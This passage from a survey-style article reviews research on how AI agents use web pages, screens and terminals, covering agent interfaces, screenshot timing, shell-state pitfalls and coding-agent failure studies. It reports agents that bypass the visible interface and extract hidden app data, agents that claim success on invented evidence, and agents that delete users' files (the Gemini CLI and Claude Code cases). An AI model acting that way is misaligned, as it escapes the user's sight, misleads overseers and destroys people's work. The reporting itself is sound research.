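Lù and colleagues also reject the application programming interfaces (APIs) that many websites already have as an alternative. An API often offers fewer actions than the page, may limit how often an agent can send requests, and may lack a command even for sorting a list of products on the screen. An agent with a powerful API key could also bypass password prompts. With an interface made for agents, a website could set their permissions separately, for example allowing them to do more than the API permits but less than a human customer can. Lù and colleagues offer six principles, including common standards, safety and compact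 observations, but deliberately no prototype.

VOIX, the system that Schultze and colleagues built, puts much of this idea into practice with two new HTML elements. A `<context>` element contains facts about the page in plain text, and a `<tool>` element declares an action. The travel website's privacy dialog might add:

```
<context name="privacy">A privacy dialog is open. Analytics: off.</context>
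<tool name="confirm_privacy" description="Save the choices and close the dialog"></tool>
```

A browser extension collects these declarations and sends them to the model with the user's request. The model picks a tool, the extension notifies the page, and the page's own code carries out the action. The agent doesn't need coordinates, and the website never receives the user's conversation with the model.

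Sixteen people with varying experience of web development tried VOIX in a three-day hackathon, and all six teams produced working applications. They rated its usability at 72 out of 100, slightly above the usual average of 68. Schultze and colleagues then timed 11 tasks in three of these applications. Adding a blue triangle to a drawing took 2.3 seconds with VOIX, 27 seconds with Perplexity's Comet browser and 25 seconds with BrowserGym, a research harness. Creating a week's exercise plan took 14 seconds with VOIX, almost four minutes with Comet and 21 minutes with BrowserGym. Comet failed one task and BrowserGym two. The comparison favours VOIX because the teams had already built suitable tools into these applications, but it shows how many steps a suitable tool can save.

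VOIX's main weakness is coverage. It works only on websites whose owners add the declarations, and the agent can't perform an action that has no tool. Small tools that copy individual clicks save little time, while a large one such as "create a training plan" may not fit what a particular user wants.

Owners must also keep the declarations consistent with the page. If the travel site adds a warning to its dialog that confirming will delete saved searches, but nobody updates the `<context>` element, the agent can't read the warning that the user sees. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that declarations may fall out of step with the visible page, especially in large, old codebases, but their three-day study was too short to measure how often this happens.

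### One interface for people and agents

Gao's design system, Affora, avoids a second interface. Its reusable web controls and rules keep names, states, choices and results in the page's code, while leaving designers free to change how the page looks. Gao based the rules on three studies that used small and mid-sized models.

The first study compared 60 kinds of control, each built in plain HTML and with eight popular libraries of ready-made controls. A mid-sized model succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts with plain HTML and in 68 to 87 per cent with the libraries. Typical failures involved choices that appeared only after a click, controls with unclear roles or states, and results that left little trace in the page. In a separate series of repairs, correcting the controls' roles and names raised success from 43 to 67 per cent, and also exposing their choices and current state raised it to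 90 per cent.

In the second study, Gao kept this underlying structure fixed and changed the appearance of five controls across 16 visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the page's code succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, the same as with the browser's standard appearance. Agents that worked from images scored 92 per cent, against 94 per cent with standard controls. Making visual cues stronger or weaker had no clear effect either. But the images in that last test had numbered marks on the controls, so the result may not hold for an agent that has to find a button from pixels alone.

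The third study turned seven established design principles into pairs of interfaces. Error messages that explained how to fix a problem helped agents recover. Extra confirmation steps required more actions, as did splitting a form into several pages, which brought no demonstrated gain in completed tasks. Explaining why a greyed-out control was unavailable brought no consistent benefit. Gao measured the extra work that confirmations add but not the mistakes they might prevent, so the results don't show that confirmations are useless.

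Gao then compared Affora with other ways of helping agents, on tasks in websites built for the purpose:

| Help for the agent | Main tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 60 | 28 of 33 |
| Extra labels for assistive software and structured data | 45 of 60 | 29 of 33 |
| A separate text file of instructions | 60 of 60 | 32 of 33 |
| Affora | 60 of 60 | 33 of 33 |

The text file did almost as well as the redesigned interface, which weakens the performance case for a redesign. Affora's advantage is that its information is part of the same controls the user operates, whereas a separate file can become outdated without anyone noticing.

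Affora's rules cover only faults that someone has already identified, so its benefits on websites Gao had not built depended on whether those sites had these faults. In one administrative application, success at finding items behind misleading labels rose from 16 of 71 attempts to 46 of 72. In a customer-management program, it hardly changed, going from 71 of 98 to 70 of 99. On a simulated shop whose option buttons were hidden in the code, the published rules made no difference (9 of 117 both times), but success rose to 80 of 117 after Gao added a rule for that pattern.

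In one publishing workflow, Affora reduced the number of actions by 21 to 40 per cent, though each figure comes from only one or two pairs of successful runs. The method requires developers to rebuild their controls. Gao has not tested it outside the web or studied whether people find the revised interfaces as easy to use as the originals.

### Screenshots as the common format

An agent can work from screenshots without the cooperation of the software's owner, whether the software is an old accounting program or a new website. In its coverage of GPT-6 Astra, TechRadar argues that a business can automate many tasks without special APIs or connectors if the agent can use the programs the business already has. OSWorld 2.0 scores have risen since June without any redesign of the benchmark's applications, which supports this argument.

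Agents are still slow and often expensive. In June, the best configuration cost $72 per task and did not finish four tasks in five. OpenAI has since reported simulated times of about 40 minutes per task for Astra and 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the offline part of the benchmark. VOIX completed its much smaller tasks in seconds because one tool call replaced repeated looking and clicking.

An agent that sees the same screen as its user may also act through other channels, and someone watching the screen could miss those steps. OSWorld 2.0 reports that in 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33 per cent of tasks and extracted an application's hidden internal data in about 14 per cent.

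Gao suggests letting agents act through tools while the shared interface shows what they change. The VOIX applications already work this way to some extent. When the agent calls the tool for a blue triangle, the triangle appears on the user's canvas. In software whose owner expects agents to use it often, this combination gives agents the speed of tools and lets the user check the result. Most existing programs have no such tools, so agents will still need screenshots to use them.

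## What does an agent miss between one screenshot and the next?

Most agents that operate a screen work from still images. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval between screenshots at three to five seconds. The model never sees anything that appears and disappears between screenshots, and it receives no sound. An agent can therefore miss brief messages such as "Saved", most of a video, and everything people say in a meeting.

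The harness usually waits for a set time after each action, but no single setting suits every program. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) found waits from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld. They measured a median of 1.2 seconds for the screen to settle after an action, but about one action in a hundred needed 16 seconds or more. If the wait is too short, the screenshot may show a half-drawn page. A long wait wastes time, and the agent may miss a brief message that appears and disappears during it.

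### Events that neither screenshot shows

*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 desktop tasks in which something important can happen between two screenshots. In one task, a web page briefly displays a cache error message with an instruction to click "Refresh". The message is gone by the next screenshot, and an ordinary agent keeps clicking "Login". Keeping more old screenshots in the prompt doesn't help, because none of them contains the message. In the POMDP notation, it is missing from the entire history *h*ₜ.

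Other tasks involve an inbox that changes while the agent works, a setting the user chose a moment ago, or an instruction in a video's subtitles. The best existing agent that Liu and colleagues tested used Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and completed 15.1 per cent of the tasks. The same model completed 25.8 per cent of OSWorld's tasks. The other models were also small or fairly old, so these scores are a poor guide to the best current agents.

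Their own agent, DynamicUI, receives a recording of the screen. It sorts the frames into groups of similar images, takes one frame from each group and rates its relevance to the task. If no frame rates highly enough, it doubles the number of groups and tries again. Choosing frames this way raised the score only to 17.4 per cent, or about three extra tasks. The full agent completed 22.1 per cent of the tasks, and most of the remaining gain came from adding a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, to review the agent's progress. When Qwen3-VL-8B did the reviewing itself, the score fell to 11.3 per cent.

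### Four events and four failures

A change on the screen can spoil an action at several points. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, divide each response into four events:

- *E*, environment change: something that matters to the task changes.
- *O*, observation: a new screenshot becomes available to the agent's software.
- *D*, decision: the action becomes final.
- *A*, receipt: the application receives the action.

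Developers often measure only the time from *O* to *A*, which hides the cause of a failure. Suppose the harness takes a screenshot at 0 seconds, the click becomes final at 5 seconds and the application receives it at 5.2 seconds. The click can fail in four ways, all with the same response time:

| Failure | What happens on the screen | Why the click fails | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | A warning not to click appears at 1 s and vanishes at 3 s | No screenshot contains the warning | Capturing the screen while the model works |
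| Stale | The button moves at 2 s, and the harness takes a new screenshot at 3 s | The decision still relies on the screenshot from 0 s | Using the newer screenshot to change the pending click |
| Invalidated | The button moves at 5.1 s | The click was right when it became final but wrong on arrival | Delivering the click sooner |
| Late | The application stops accepting the click at 4 s | The click arrives 1.2 s after the deadline | Choosing and delivering the click sooner |

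These categories can overlap. If a notification disappears just after the agent commits to clicking it, the click is both invalidated and late. Chen and Wang also use "stale" more narrowly than usual, requiring that a newer observation was available before the decision became final.

### What happens when the screen stops waiting

To separate these failures, Chen and Wang built ChronotopeGym, a set of five small tasks. The agent has to click a notification before it disappears, click a moving balloon, type a four-digit code that may change, press a button that a banner may push down the page, or follow a trading signal that may switch from "buy" to "sell". Each task runs under three conditions:

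- In Paused, the task stands still while the agent responds.
- In Replay, the agent receives changing screenshots, but an action that was right for the first one still counts.
- In Live, the agent receives the same screenshots at the same times, but the action has to be right when it arrives.

A drop from Paused to Replay would mean that the changing images confuse the agent. A drop from Replay to Live means that the agent chose a suitable action, but the task changed before it acted. Chen and Wang report that an agent with separate steps for planning an action and finding its coordinates succeeded in 96 per cent of Replay trials and 29 per cent of Live trials. They don't specify the task.

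The detailed results show even sharper drops. On the notification task, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial and failed every Live one. It took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification lasted only 4 seconds. On the balloon and trading tasks, success also fell from 100 per cent to zero, although the agent met the deadline.

The balloon's speed and the agent's delay determine how far a click misses. If the balloon moves at a constant speed *v* and the agent aims at its centre in the first screenshot, then

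distance missed = *v* × (*t*(*A*) − *t*(*O*)),

where *t*(*O*) is the time of that screenshot and *t*(*A*) is the time at which the click arrives. Take the 5.3 seconds from the notification task as the delay:

- At 2 pixels per second, the click is 2 × 5.3 = 10.6 pixels from the centre.
- At 4 pixels per second, it is 21.2 pixels away.
- At 16 pixels per second, it is 84.8 pixels away.

In the experiment, the original click always hit the balloon when it moved at 2 pixels per second and always missed at 4. This would fit a balloon that extends somewhere between 11 and 21 pixels from its centre.

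Chen and Wang then changed only which screenshot supplied the click position, keeping the model's working time and the moments of decision and arrival the same. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, every click missed when it was based on the first screenshot and hit when it was based on the latest screenshot before the decision. The agent responded no faster, but in the formula, *t*(*O*) had moved much closer to *t*(*A*).

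These tasks are small and artificial. Each isolates one kind of change, and Chen and Wang chose when and how fast it happens. A model that always takes about 5 seconds will pass every trial at one speed and fail every trial at a slightly higher one. The percentages show how such failures arise but don't measure how often they occur in ordinary work.

In 100 OSWorld tasks, Su and colleagues found that the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the next action in 17.4 per cent of steps, with a fixed wait after each action. But the area around the target changed in only 1.2 per cent of actions that had a target. On an ordinary desktop, most changes happen away from where the agent is about to click. Few of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows involve a continuously changing screen.

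### Capturing frames and sound between steps

The Agent-Computer Observation Interface, which Li and Shi developed, records what happens while the model works and includes it in the next prompt. The model doesn't need retraining, because everything arrives as images and text. The interface has three parts:

- A program samples the screen about three times a second, skips any frame in which fewer than 1 per cent of the pixels have changed, and keeps at most five frames per step.
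- When the computer plays sound above a set volume, a speech-recognition model writes a transcript. Each recording overlaps the previous one by about 3.5 seconds, so that a sentence doesn't get lost at the boundary.
- With each action, the model also writes a short description of what is new on the screen. This text stays in the prompt after the harness has removed the images.

In one test, a website rotated through five customer reviews, and the agent had to count those containing the word "excellent". No single screenshot showed all five. The agent described the reviews as they appeared and gave the correct answer, two, at its third step. In another test, a speaker in a meeting announced a new launch date. The ordinary agent spent all 15 of its steps waiting and never heard the date. The agent with the interface read the date in the transcript and entered it at the second step.

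Li and Shi tested the interface on DynaCU-Bench, their set of 100 browser tasks with moving or spoken content. The interface also gives the model a list of the page's controls and a more orderly record of earlier steps, and these prompt changes could help even without new frames or sound. The table therefore shows the effect of the new prompt format alone, then the effect of the full interface.

| Model | Screenshots | New prompt format only | Full interface | Average time per task |
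|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 57% | 82% | 41 s → 46 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 37% | 48% | 57% | 27 s → 51 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21% | 46% | 69% | 55 s → 62 s |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18% | 34% | 55% | 117 s → 114 s |
| Fara-7B | 17% | 21% | 34% | 35 s → 91 s |

For Claude, the new format accounts for 19 of the 44 points gained, the written descriptions for 18, transcripts for six and extra frames by themselves for one. Claude still scored 74 per cent when the harness deleted each description right after the model wrote it. Much of the benefit seems to come from having the model describe what has changed, even if it never reads the description again.

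The agents needed fewer steps, which cut token use by 15 to 50 per cent on the three commercial models in the table. But most tasks took longer, and Claude's score on ten browser games fell from five to two because the extra processing slowed its reactions. Extra images can also lower scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 45 per cent with the full interface and 57 per cent without the frames. The interface can still miss events shorter than about 300 milliseconds, and it transcribes speech but not warning sounds. If the model misreads a number and writes it in a description, the error stays in the prompt.

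The case for the extra frames is weaker than the case for sound and the new format. Su and colleagues retested the interface, without the list of controls, on 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that need no audio. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, the interface scored 37.4 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent for the ordinary agent. Li and Shi used a different model, so the two results don't directly conflict.

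### Choosing when to look

Extra frames tell the model what happened while it was working, but only at its next step. Su and colleagues designed NightWatch to step in sooner. A second, much smaller model monitors the screen while the main model works. The software compares frames ten times a second, and after a noticeable change it sends the small model the relevant images with a set of fixed questions, for instance whether a new dialog has appeared. The small model returns a probability for each answer, and simple rules then decide whether to intervene:

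- **Interrupt.** If a dialog, an error or a different page appears while the main model is still working, the software cancels the reply and starts again from a new screenshot. On a server dashboard, a second alarm went off while the agent was dealing with the first, and the restarted agent acknowledged it in time.
- **Void.** If the target has moved, changed or disappeared, the software discards the action before sending it. In a colour-matching game, the coloured squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds that the model took to produce a click. The click would have landed on orange instead of cyan.
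- **Wake.** After an action, the software takes the next screenshot as soon as the small model judges that the screen has settled.

The three interventions halved the share of OSWorld steps in which the screen changed before the action, from 17.4 to 8.3 per cent. Time spent outside the main model's reasoning fell by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. Total time fell by only 8 per cent, because reasoning takes up most of it. The agent completed 68.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66.3 per cent for the ordinary agent, a difference within the variation between runs. NightWatch discarded three actions per hundred tasks, so nearly all the time saved came from shorter waits.

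On the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, NightWatch raised MiMo-V2.6-Flash's score from 39.5 to 44.2 per cent and left Qwen3.8-27B's at 34.7 per cent. MiMo's gain may be partly chance. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary two-second wait in their own software, MiMo scored 33.3 per cent. That is 6.2 points below the original 39.5, a larger difference than the 4.7 points they credit to NightWatch.

A simpler program could check for changed pixels just before each click, but it can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters. Su and colleagues tried such a method, PUSV, and it performed worse than the ordinary agent on DynaCU-Bench, mainly on live dashboards and brief notifications.

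NightWatch adds little to the cost of using the main model, but its small model ran on a separate graphics processor. In a whack-a-mole game, NightWatch discarded a click on an empty hole, and the agent aimed again. The agent won all three runs with NightWatch and lost all three without it. But NightWatch can't make the main model respond faster, and the agent failed 21 of the 49 tasks in every run, with or without it. On those tasks, the main model took an average of 9.1 seconds per step to reply, often longer than the relevant message or game position lasted.

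### Revising an action before sending it

Starting again from a new screenshot requires another model call, and the screen may change during that call too. Chronotope, the controller that Chen and Wang propose, tries to reuse the action the model has already chosen. It continues to collect screenshots while the model chooses an action, then checks the action against the latest screenshot before sending it. The controller keeps the action if it still fits, replaces the position or text if only that part is out of date, and calls the model again if the action itself is now wrong.

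Chen and Wang compared these options with Qwen3.8-27B, running 100 trials for each result:

| Change while the model works | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
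| Code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0% | Not reported | 100% |

Restarting works when the screen changes once and then stays still. When the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second, restarting took the agent from always succeeding to always failing, because the extra call gave the balloon time to move out of reach. A restart added as much as 6.1 seconds, while an update took about a thousandth of a second. Updating also helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, but less reliably. At 8 pixels per second, it raised that model's success rate from 0 to 69 per cent.

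With the same 27-billion-parameter model, Chronotope also responded in 85.5 per cent less time than Agent S3, an open-source agent that makes separate model calls to review its progress and locate targets. When the notification lasted 8 seconds, Chronotope clicked it in every trial and Agent S3 in none. Chronotope saved most of this time by having the model write less. Running the controller on the graphics processor, which Chen and Wang present as a central part of the design, cut the total time by only 2.4 per cent.

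The updates in these experiments were specific to each task, so a developer has to know in advance what might change and how to find its new value. Chen and Wang suggest that another model could work this out for unfamiliar programs, but calling it repeatedly would bring back some of the delay. Updating also can't correct a "buy" order after the signal has switched to "sell", because the agent then has to make a new decision. When the notification lasted only one second, neither Chronotope nor Agent S3 clicked it in time with any of the models tested.

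## What does a terminal leave out, and what do coding agents wrongly assume?

A terminal is a text channel to a computer, where a user or agent enters commands and a shell runs them. In some ways this suits language models better than a screen does. Bin and colleagues note that printed output, error messages and logs all arrive as text, whereas an agent on a desktop has to infer much of the computer's state from a visual layout. But a command prints only what its programmer chose to print, and many commands print nothing when they succeed. A coding agent therefore has to assume much about the computer, and a wrong assumption may cause no error for many steps.

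### State that the output need not show

A person at a terminal usually sees a prompt such as `alice@laptop:~/site$`, which shows the user, the machine and the current folder before every command. A harness that returns only a command's output drops this reminder. The following parts of the computer's state can then change what a command does without appearing in the reply:

| State | How it can mislead an agent | A command that shows it |
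|---|---|---|
| Working directory, the folder in which commands run | `touch notes` creates a file in whichever folder is current | `pwd` |
| Environment variables, named settings that programs read | With two versions of Python installed, the variable `PATH` determines which one `python` starts | `command -v python` |
| User and permissions | If root, the administrator account, creates a file, another program may be unable to change it | `id`, `ls -l` |
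| Background processes | A web server from an earlier step still runs the old code, so a test of the new code fails | `ps aux` |
| Exit status | A program can fail without printing a message | `echo $?`, immediately afterwards |

Variables are especially risky in deletion commands. The command `rm -rf "$BUILD"/*` deletes the contents of the folder whose path is stored in `BUILD`. If `BUILD` is not set, the shell replaces it with an empty string, and the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the file system. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes a real loss to a "variable collision", a clash between two uses of the same name.

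### Persistent and fresh shells

Some harnesses keep one shell open for the whole task, while others start a new one for every command. Suppose the shell starts in `/app`, and the agent runs `cd site` at one step and `touch index.html` at the next.

| | One persistent shell | A fresh shell per command |
|---|---|---|
| Folder at the start of the second step | `/app/site` | `/app` |
| File that the second step creates | `/app/site/index.html` | `/app/index.html` |
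| Text that the model receives | None | None |

When a shell closes, it loses its working directory and any variables the agent set in it, but files remain because they are on the disk. To create a file in the right directory, an agent can change directory in the same command, `cd site && touch index.html`, or use the full path, `touch /app/site/index.html`.

A persistent shell can cause the opposite mistake. If the harness has cleared or summarised the step where the agent ran `cd site`, the model's prompt may no longer contain that command, but the shell is still in that folder. Bin and colleagues note that persistent workspaces let agents build on earlier work but can also carry earlier errors forward.

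### How shortened output misleads

When a harness shortens long output, the agent may treat part of a result as the whole. Suppose a folder contains 150 files and the harness returns only the first 100 lines of `ls`. An agent looking for `settings.toml` doesn't find it in the list, concludes that it doesn't exist and writes a new one, which replaces the user's settings. If the harness also reported the total number of lines, the agent could notice that the list is incomplete. A narrower command, `ls settings.toml`, produces output short enough that the harness doesn't cut it.

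Agents also shorten output themselves, and this can hide a failure. Take `run-tests | tail -n 3`, where `run-tests` stands for any test program. The vertical bar passes the test results to `tail`, which prints the last three lines. By default, the shell reports the exit status of the last program in the chain. `tail` has done its job, so the status is 0, which means success, even if half the tests failed. The agent can keep both the results and the correct status by saving the output to a file:

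```
run-tests > log.txt 2>&1; echo $?
```

This prints the test program's own exit status, and the agent can then search `log.txt` for errors.

### When failed runs go wrong

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, looked for the step at which coding agents' runs went wrong. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 command-line tasks graded only on the final state of the computer. The agents combined three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) with seven models from 2025, three closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four open (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Kimi K2 Instruct). The researchers kept the 89 tasks that allowed a comparison across all 21 combinations. This left 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed.

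Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run. Two people then read every failed run in full and settled the final labels, marking up to three points:

- The **decisive error** is the mistake that led to the failure. Its median position was step 7.
- **Lock-in** is the point after which the agent never successfully corrected the error. The median was about step 12.
- The **first visible sign** is the first output that revealed a problem. The median was about step 16 among failed runs that had such a sign.

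The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first part of the run. The median gap between the error and lock-in within a run was one step. This is smaller than the difference of about five steps between their medians, because the median gap can't be found by subtracting one median from the other. The gap was zero in 39 per cent of failed runs and longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

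These labels depend on hindsight, because the annotators could see how each run ended before deciding where it went wrong. Lock-in means only that the agent did not recover, so a better agent might still have rescued the task. Both annotators also worked from the same model's draft, which may have contributed to their high agreement.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model could recognise a failing run without seeing how it ended. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and judged whether each had already passed lock-in. When it flagged a run, it was right 82 per cent of the time, but it detected at most 28.8 per cent of the runs that had passed lock-in. It rarely flagged a run before lock-in. When given the task's name but not its requirements, it detected 18.2 per cent.

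### Assumptions that agents did not check

The annotators assigned one cause to each decisive error:

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption, or "false premise" | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject, a tool or a programming interface | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but failing to carry it out | 8.8% |
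| Meeting an external obstacle | 8.8% |
| Misreading output | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9 per cent of the errors as epistemic, meaning that the necessary information was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. These include false premises, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature actions. They were the largest category in all 21 combinations of model and harness, making up between 44 and 80 per cent of errors.

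"Available" can mean that the information is already in the prompt or that the agent must run another command to get it. Misread output and ignored evidence together account for 8.5 per cent of failures, compared with 34.4 per cent for false premises and premature actions. These agents failed to check something much more often than they misunderstood what a command had printed.

The harness also had a large effect on overall results. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19 per cent of the tasks in MiniSWE, 30 per cent in OpenHands and 40 per cent in Terminus2. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the harnesses caused the differences.

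In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically within five steps. Visible signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74 per cent) as in failed ones (72 per cent), but agents acted on at least one such sign in 92 per cent of successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs before lock-in.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference in how attentive the agents were. Successful runs had no lock-in, so a response at any point counted. In failed runs, only responses before lock-in counted, and the first visible sign often appeared after it.

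Only 18 per cent of failed runs ended soon after lock-in. In another 24 per cent, the agent noticed that something was wrong but spent a median of 21 more steps mainly trying to fix the wrong problem. In 26 per cent of all failed runs, the agent claimed success based on invented evidence, usually starting at or after lock-in.

### A change of directory that printed nothing

In one failed run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. Git stores that history in a subfolder with the name `.git`. At step 2, the agent tried to find it and move to the folder that contained it:

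```
REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
```

`find` looks for `.git` in and below the current folder, `dirname` removes the last part of the path, and `cd` moves to the resulting folder. The command printed nothing. The agent took this as success and began building the site, but it was still in `/app`, outside the repository, and it wrote every page there. It received the message "not a git repository" only at step 23, when it tried to add the finished files to Git. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, 17 steps earlier.

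Judging from the command itself, `cd` probably succeeded, although they describe it as failing silently. If `find` finds nothing, `dirname` receives an empty path and returns `.`, the current folder. The shell then runs `cd .`, stays where it is and reports exit status 0. Checking the exit status would have falsely reassured the agent, because it shows only that `cd` reached the folder it was given, not that the folder was the right one.

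A single command would have exposed the mistake:

```
git rev-parse --show-toplevel
```

This command prints the path of the repository's top folder, or an error if it is run outside a repository. `pwd` would have printed `/app`, which helps only if the agent knows the repository is somewhere else.

An empty reply from `git rev-parse` is a warning, because the command should print a path when it succeeds. At step 6, the agent ran two other Git commands to set up a branch, and the published record shows no output from them either, although Git normally prints an error outside a repository. The agent could overlook that missing output because creating a branch often prints little.

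### "sudo: not found"

In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create the shared folder `/srv/shared` and set rules for who could use it. It began with `sudo mkdir -p /srv/shared`. The program `sudo` runs a command with an administrator's rights, and the shell replied "sudo: not found". This means that `sudo` was not installed, but the agent wrote that it did not seem to have administrator rights. It then tried:

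```
mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research
```

The shell again returned "sudo: not found", and the agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder. But the shell runs the command after `&&` only if the command before it succeeds. `mkdir` must therefore have succeeded before the shell tried to run `sudo`, so `/srv/shared` already existed.

The agent made the same mistake with a folder in `/tmp`, then created the shared folder inside its own home directory and applied the access rules there. Its final check showed the correct rules on the wrong folder. The same output listed root as the owner, so the agent had been running as the administrator and had never needed `sudo`.

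`id -u`, which prints the current user's ID, would have returned 0, the ID for root. `ls -ld /srv/shared` would have shown that the folder existed. A shell normally reports an exit status of 127 when it can't find a program. That status would again have misled the agent, this time by suggesting that the whole line had failed when its first half had succeeded.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

A coding agent that wrongly assumes a folder exists can also destroy a user's files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, this happened in July 2025 to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager using Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI. Slashdot reports that he had asked the agent to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued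 as if the folder existed.

A news report in the AI Incident Database gives Gupta's explanation of what followed. When the destination doesn't exist, the Windows `move` command renames the file instead of moving it. With three files and a missing folder called `new`, the sequence would be:

| Command | What the agent believed | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder `new` | The folder exists | `a.txt`, `b.txt`, `c.txt` |
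| Move `a.txt` to `new` | `a.txt` is in the folder | A file called `new` with the contents of `a.txt`, plus `b.txt` and `c.txt` |
| Move `b.txt` to `new` | Both files are in the folder | `new` with the contents of `b.txt`, plus `c.txt`; the contents of `a.txt` are gone |
| Move `c.txt` to `new` | All three files are in the folder | `new` with the contents of `c.txt` only |

This is the reverse of the earlier renaming example. The destination folder was missing, so each move became a rename that overwrote the previous file. When Gupta couldn't find the folder, he asked the agent to undo its work, and it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

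Gupta published his account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, under the username anuraag2601. The agent wrote in its closing message that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the move commands as successful. It wrote this after the files were lost, so the message is weak evidence of why the first command failed. The agent also wrote that its security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder. If so, a safety measure also limited its ability to check where the files had gone.

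The agent would have discovered its mistake if it had checked the destination before the first move. In PowerShell, a Windows shell, `Test-Path new -PathType Container` prints `True` if the folder exists and `False` if it doesn't, so the agent doesn't have to guess what a lack of output means.

More recent agents can also misjudge what a folder is. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code cleared out a test copy of a developer's project. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location, in this case the developer's live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files in less than two minutes. The deletion also damaged the Git repository, which could still list thousands of filenames but could no longer restore their contents. Running `dir /al`, which lists such links, could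 have revealed them beforehand. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

### Training agents to predict a command's result

An agent that writes down what it expects from a command can compare the prediction with the result. Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, train coding agents to do this. Before each action, the model writes:

- a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is still broken;
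- a forecast of whether any test in the command will pass or fail, and whether the command will exit cleanly;
- a decision to trust the forecast or abstain.

The harness then runs the command, and a fixed program compares the result with the forecast.

Training has two stages. The model first imitates successful runs in which the forecasts already match the recorded results. It then makes its own attempts and learns from what its commands actually do. On steps where a test gives a clear result, a trusted forecast earns a reward of *α* if it is right and a penalty of *γ* if it is wrong. If the forecast has probability *q* of being right, then

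expected reward for trusting = *qα* − (1 − *q*)*γ*.

Ge and colleagues choose a target accuracy *q*\* and set

*γ* = *αq*\* / (1 − *q*\*),

so the expected reward is positive only when *q* is greater than *q*\*. With a target of 75 per cent, for example, a wrong forecast would cost three times as much as a right one earns. Abstaining carries a fixed cost, so the model can't avoid all risk by never trusting its forecasts.

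The method also compares steps with the same forecast across several attempts at one task. This lets it reward or penalize individual steps, whereas ordinary training of this kind rewards only the final result.

The table compares ANTE with agents that had matching training but made no forecasts. SWE-bench Verified consists of real faults in software projects. The tests used a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified and a 9-billion-parameter model on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

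| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Matching training, no forecasts | 51.0% | 18.0% |
| The same, with a written memory of past steps | 52.4% | 20.2% |
| ANTE without credit for single steps | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| ANTE | 57.2% | 24.7% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified came from training that both kinds of agent received. The full method added 6.2 points there and 6.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. During the second stage, the share of test results that the larger model predicted correctly also rose from 44 to 69 per cent.

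Ge and colleagues also use the forecasts to choose between actions. When the model abstains or predicts a failed test, it proposes three alternatives, ranks all four actions by their forecasts and runs only the best. This raised the larger model's score slightly, to 57.8 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.4 points and used about 31 per cent more tokens.

In one example, agents had to repair a fault in a Python library that handles web requests. The agent without forecasts wrote a repair that worked in Python 2 but caused an error in Python 3, then dismissed the error as unrelated and submitted the repair anyway. The ANTE agent recognised that the fault was specific to Python 2 and used an existing function that works in both versions.

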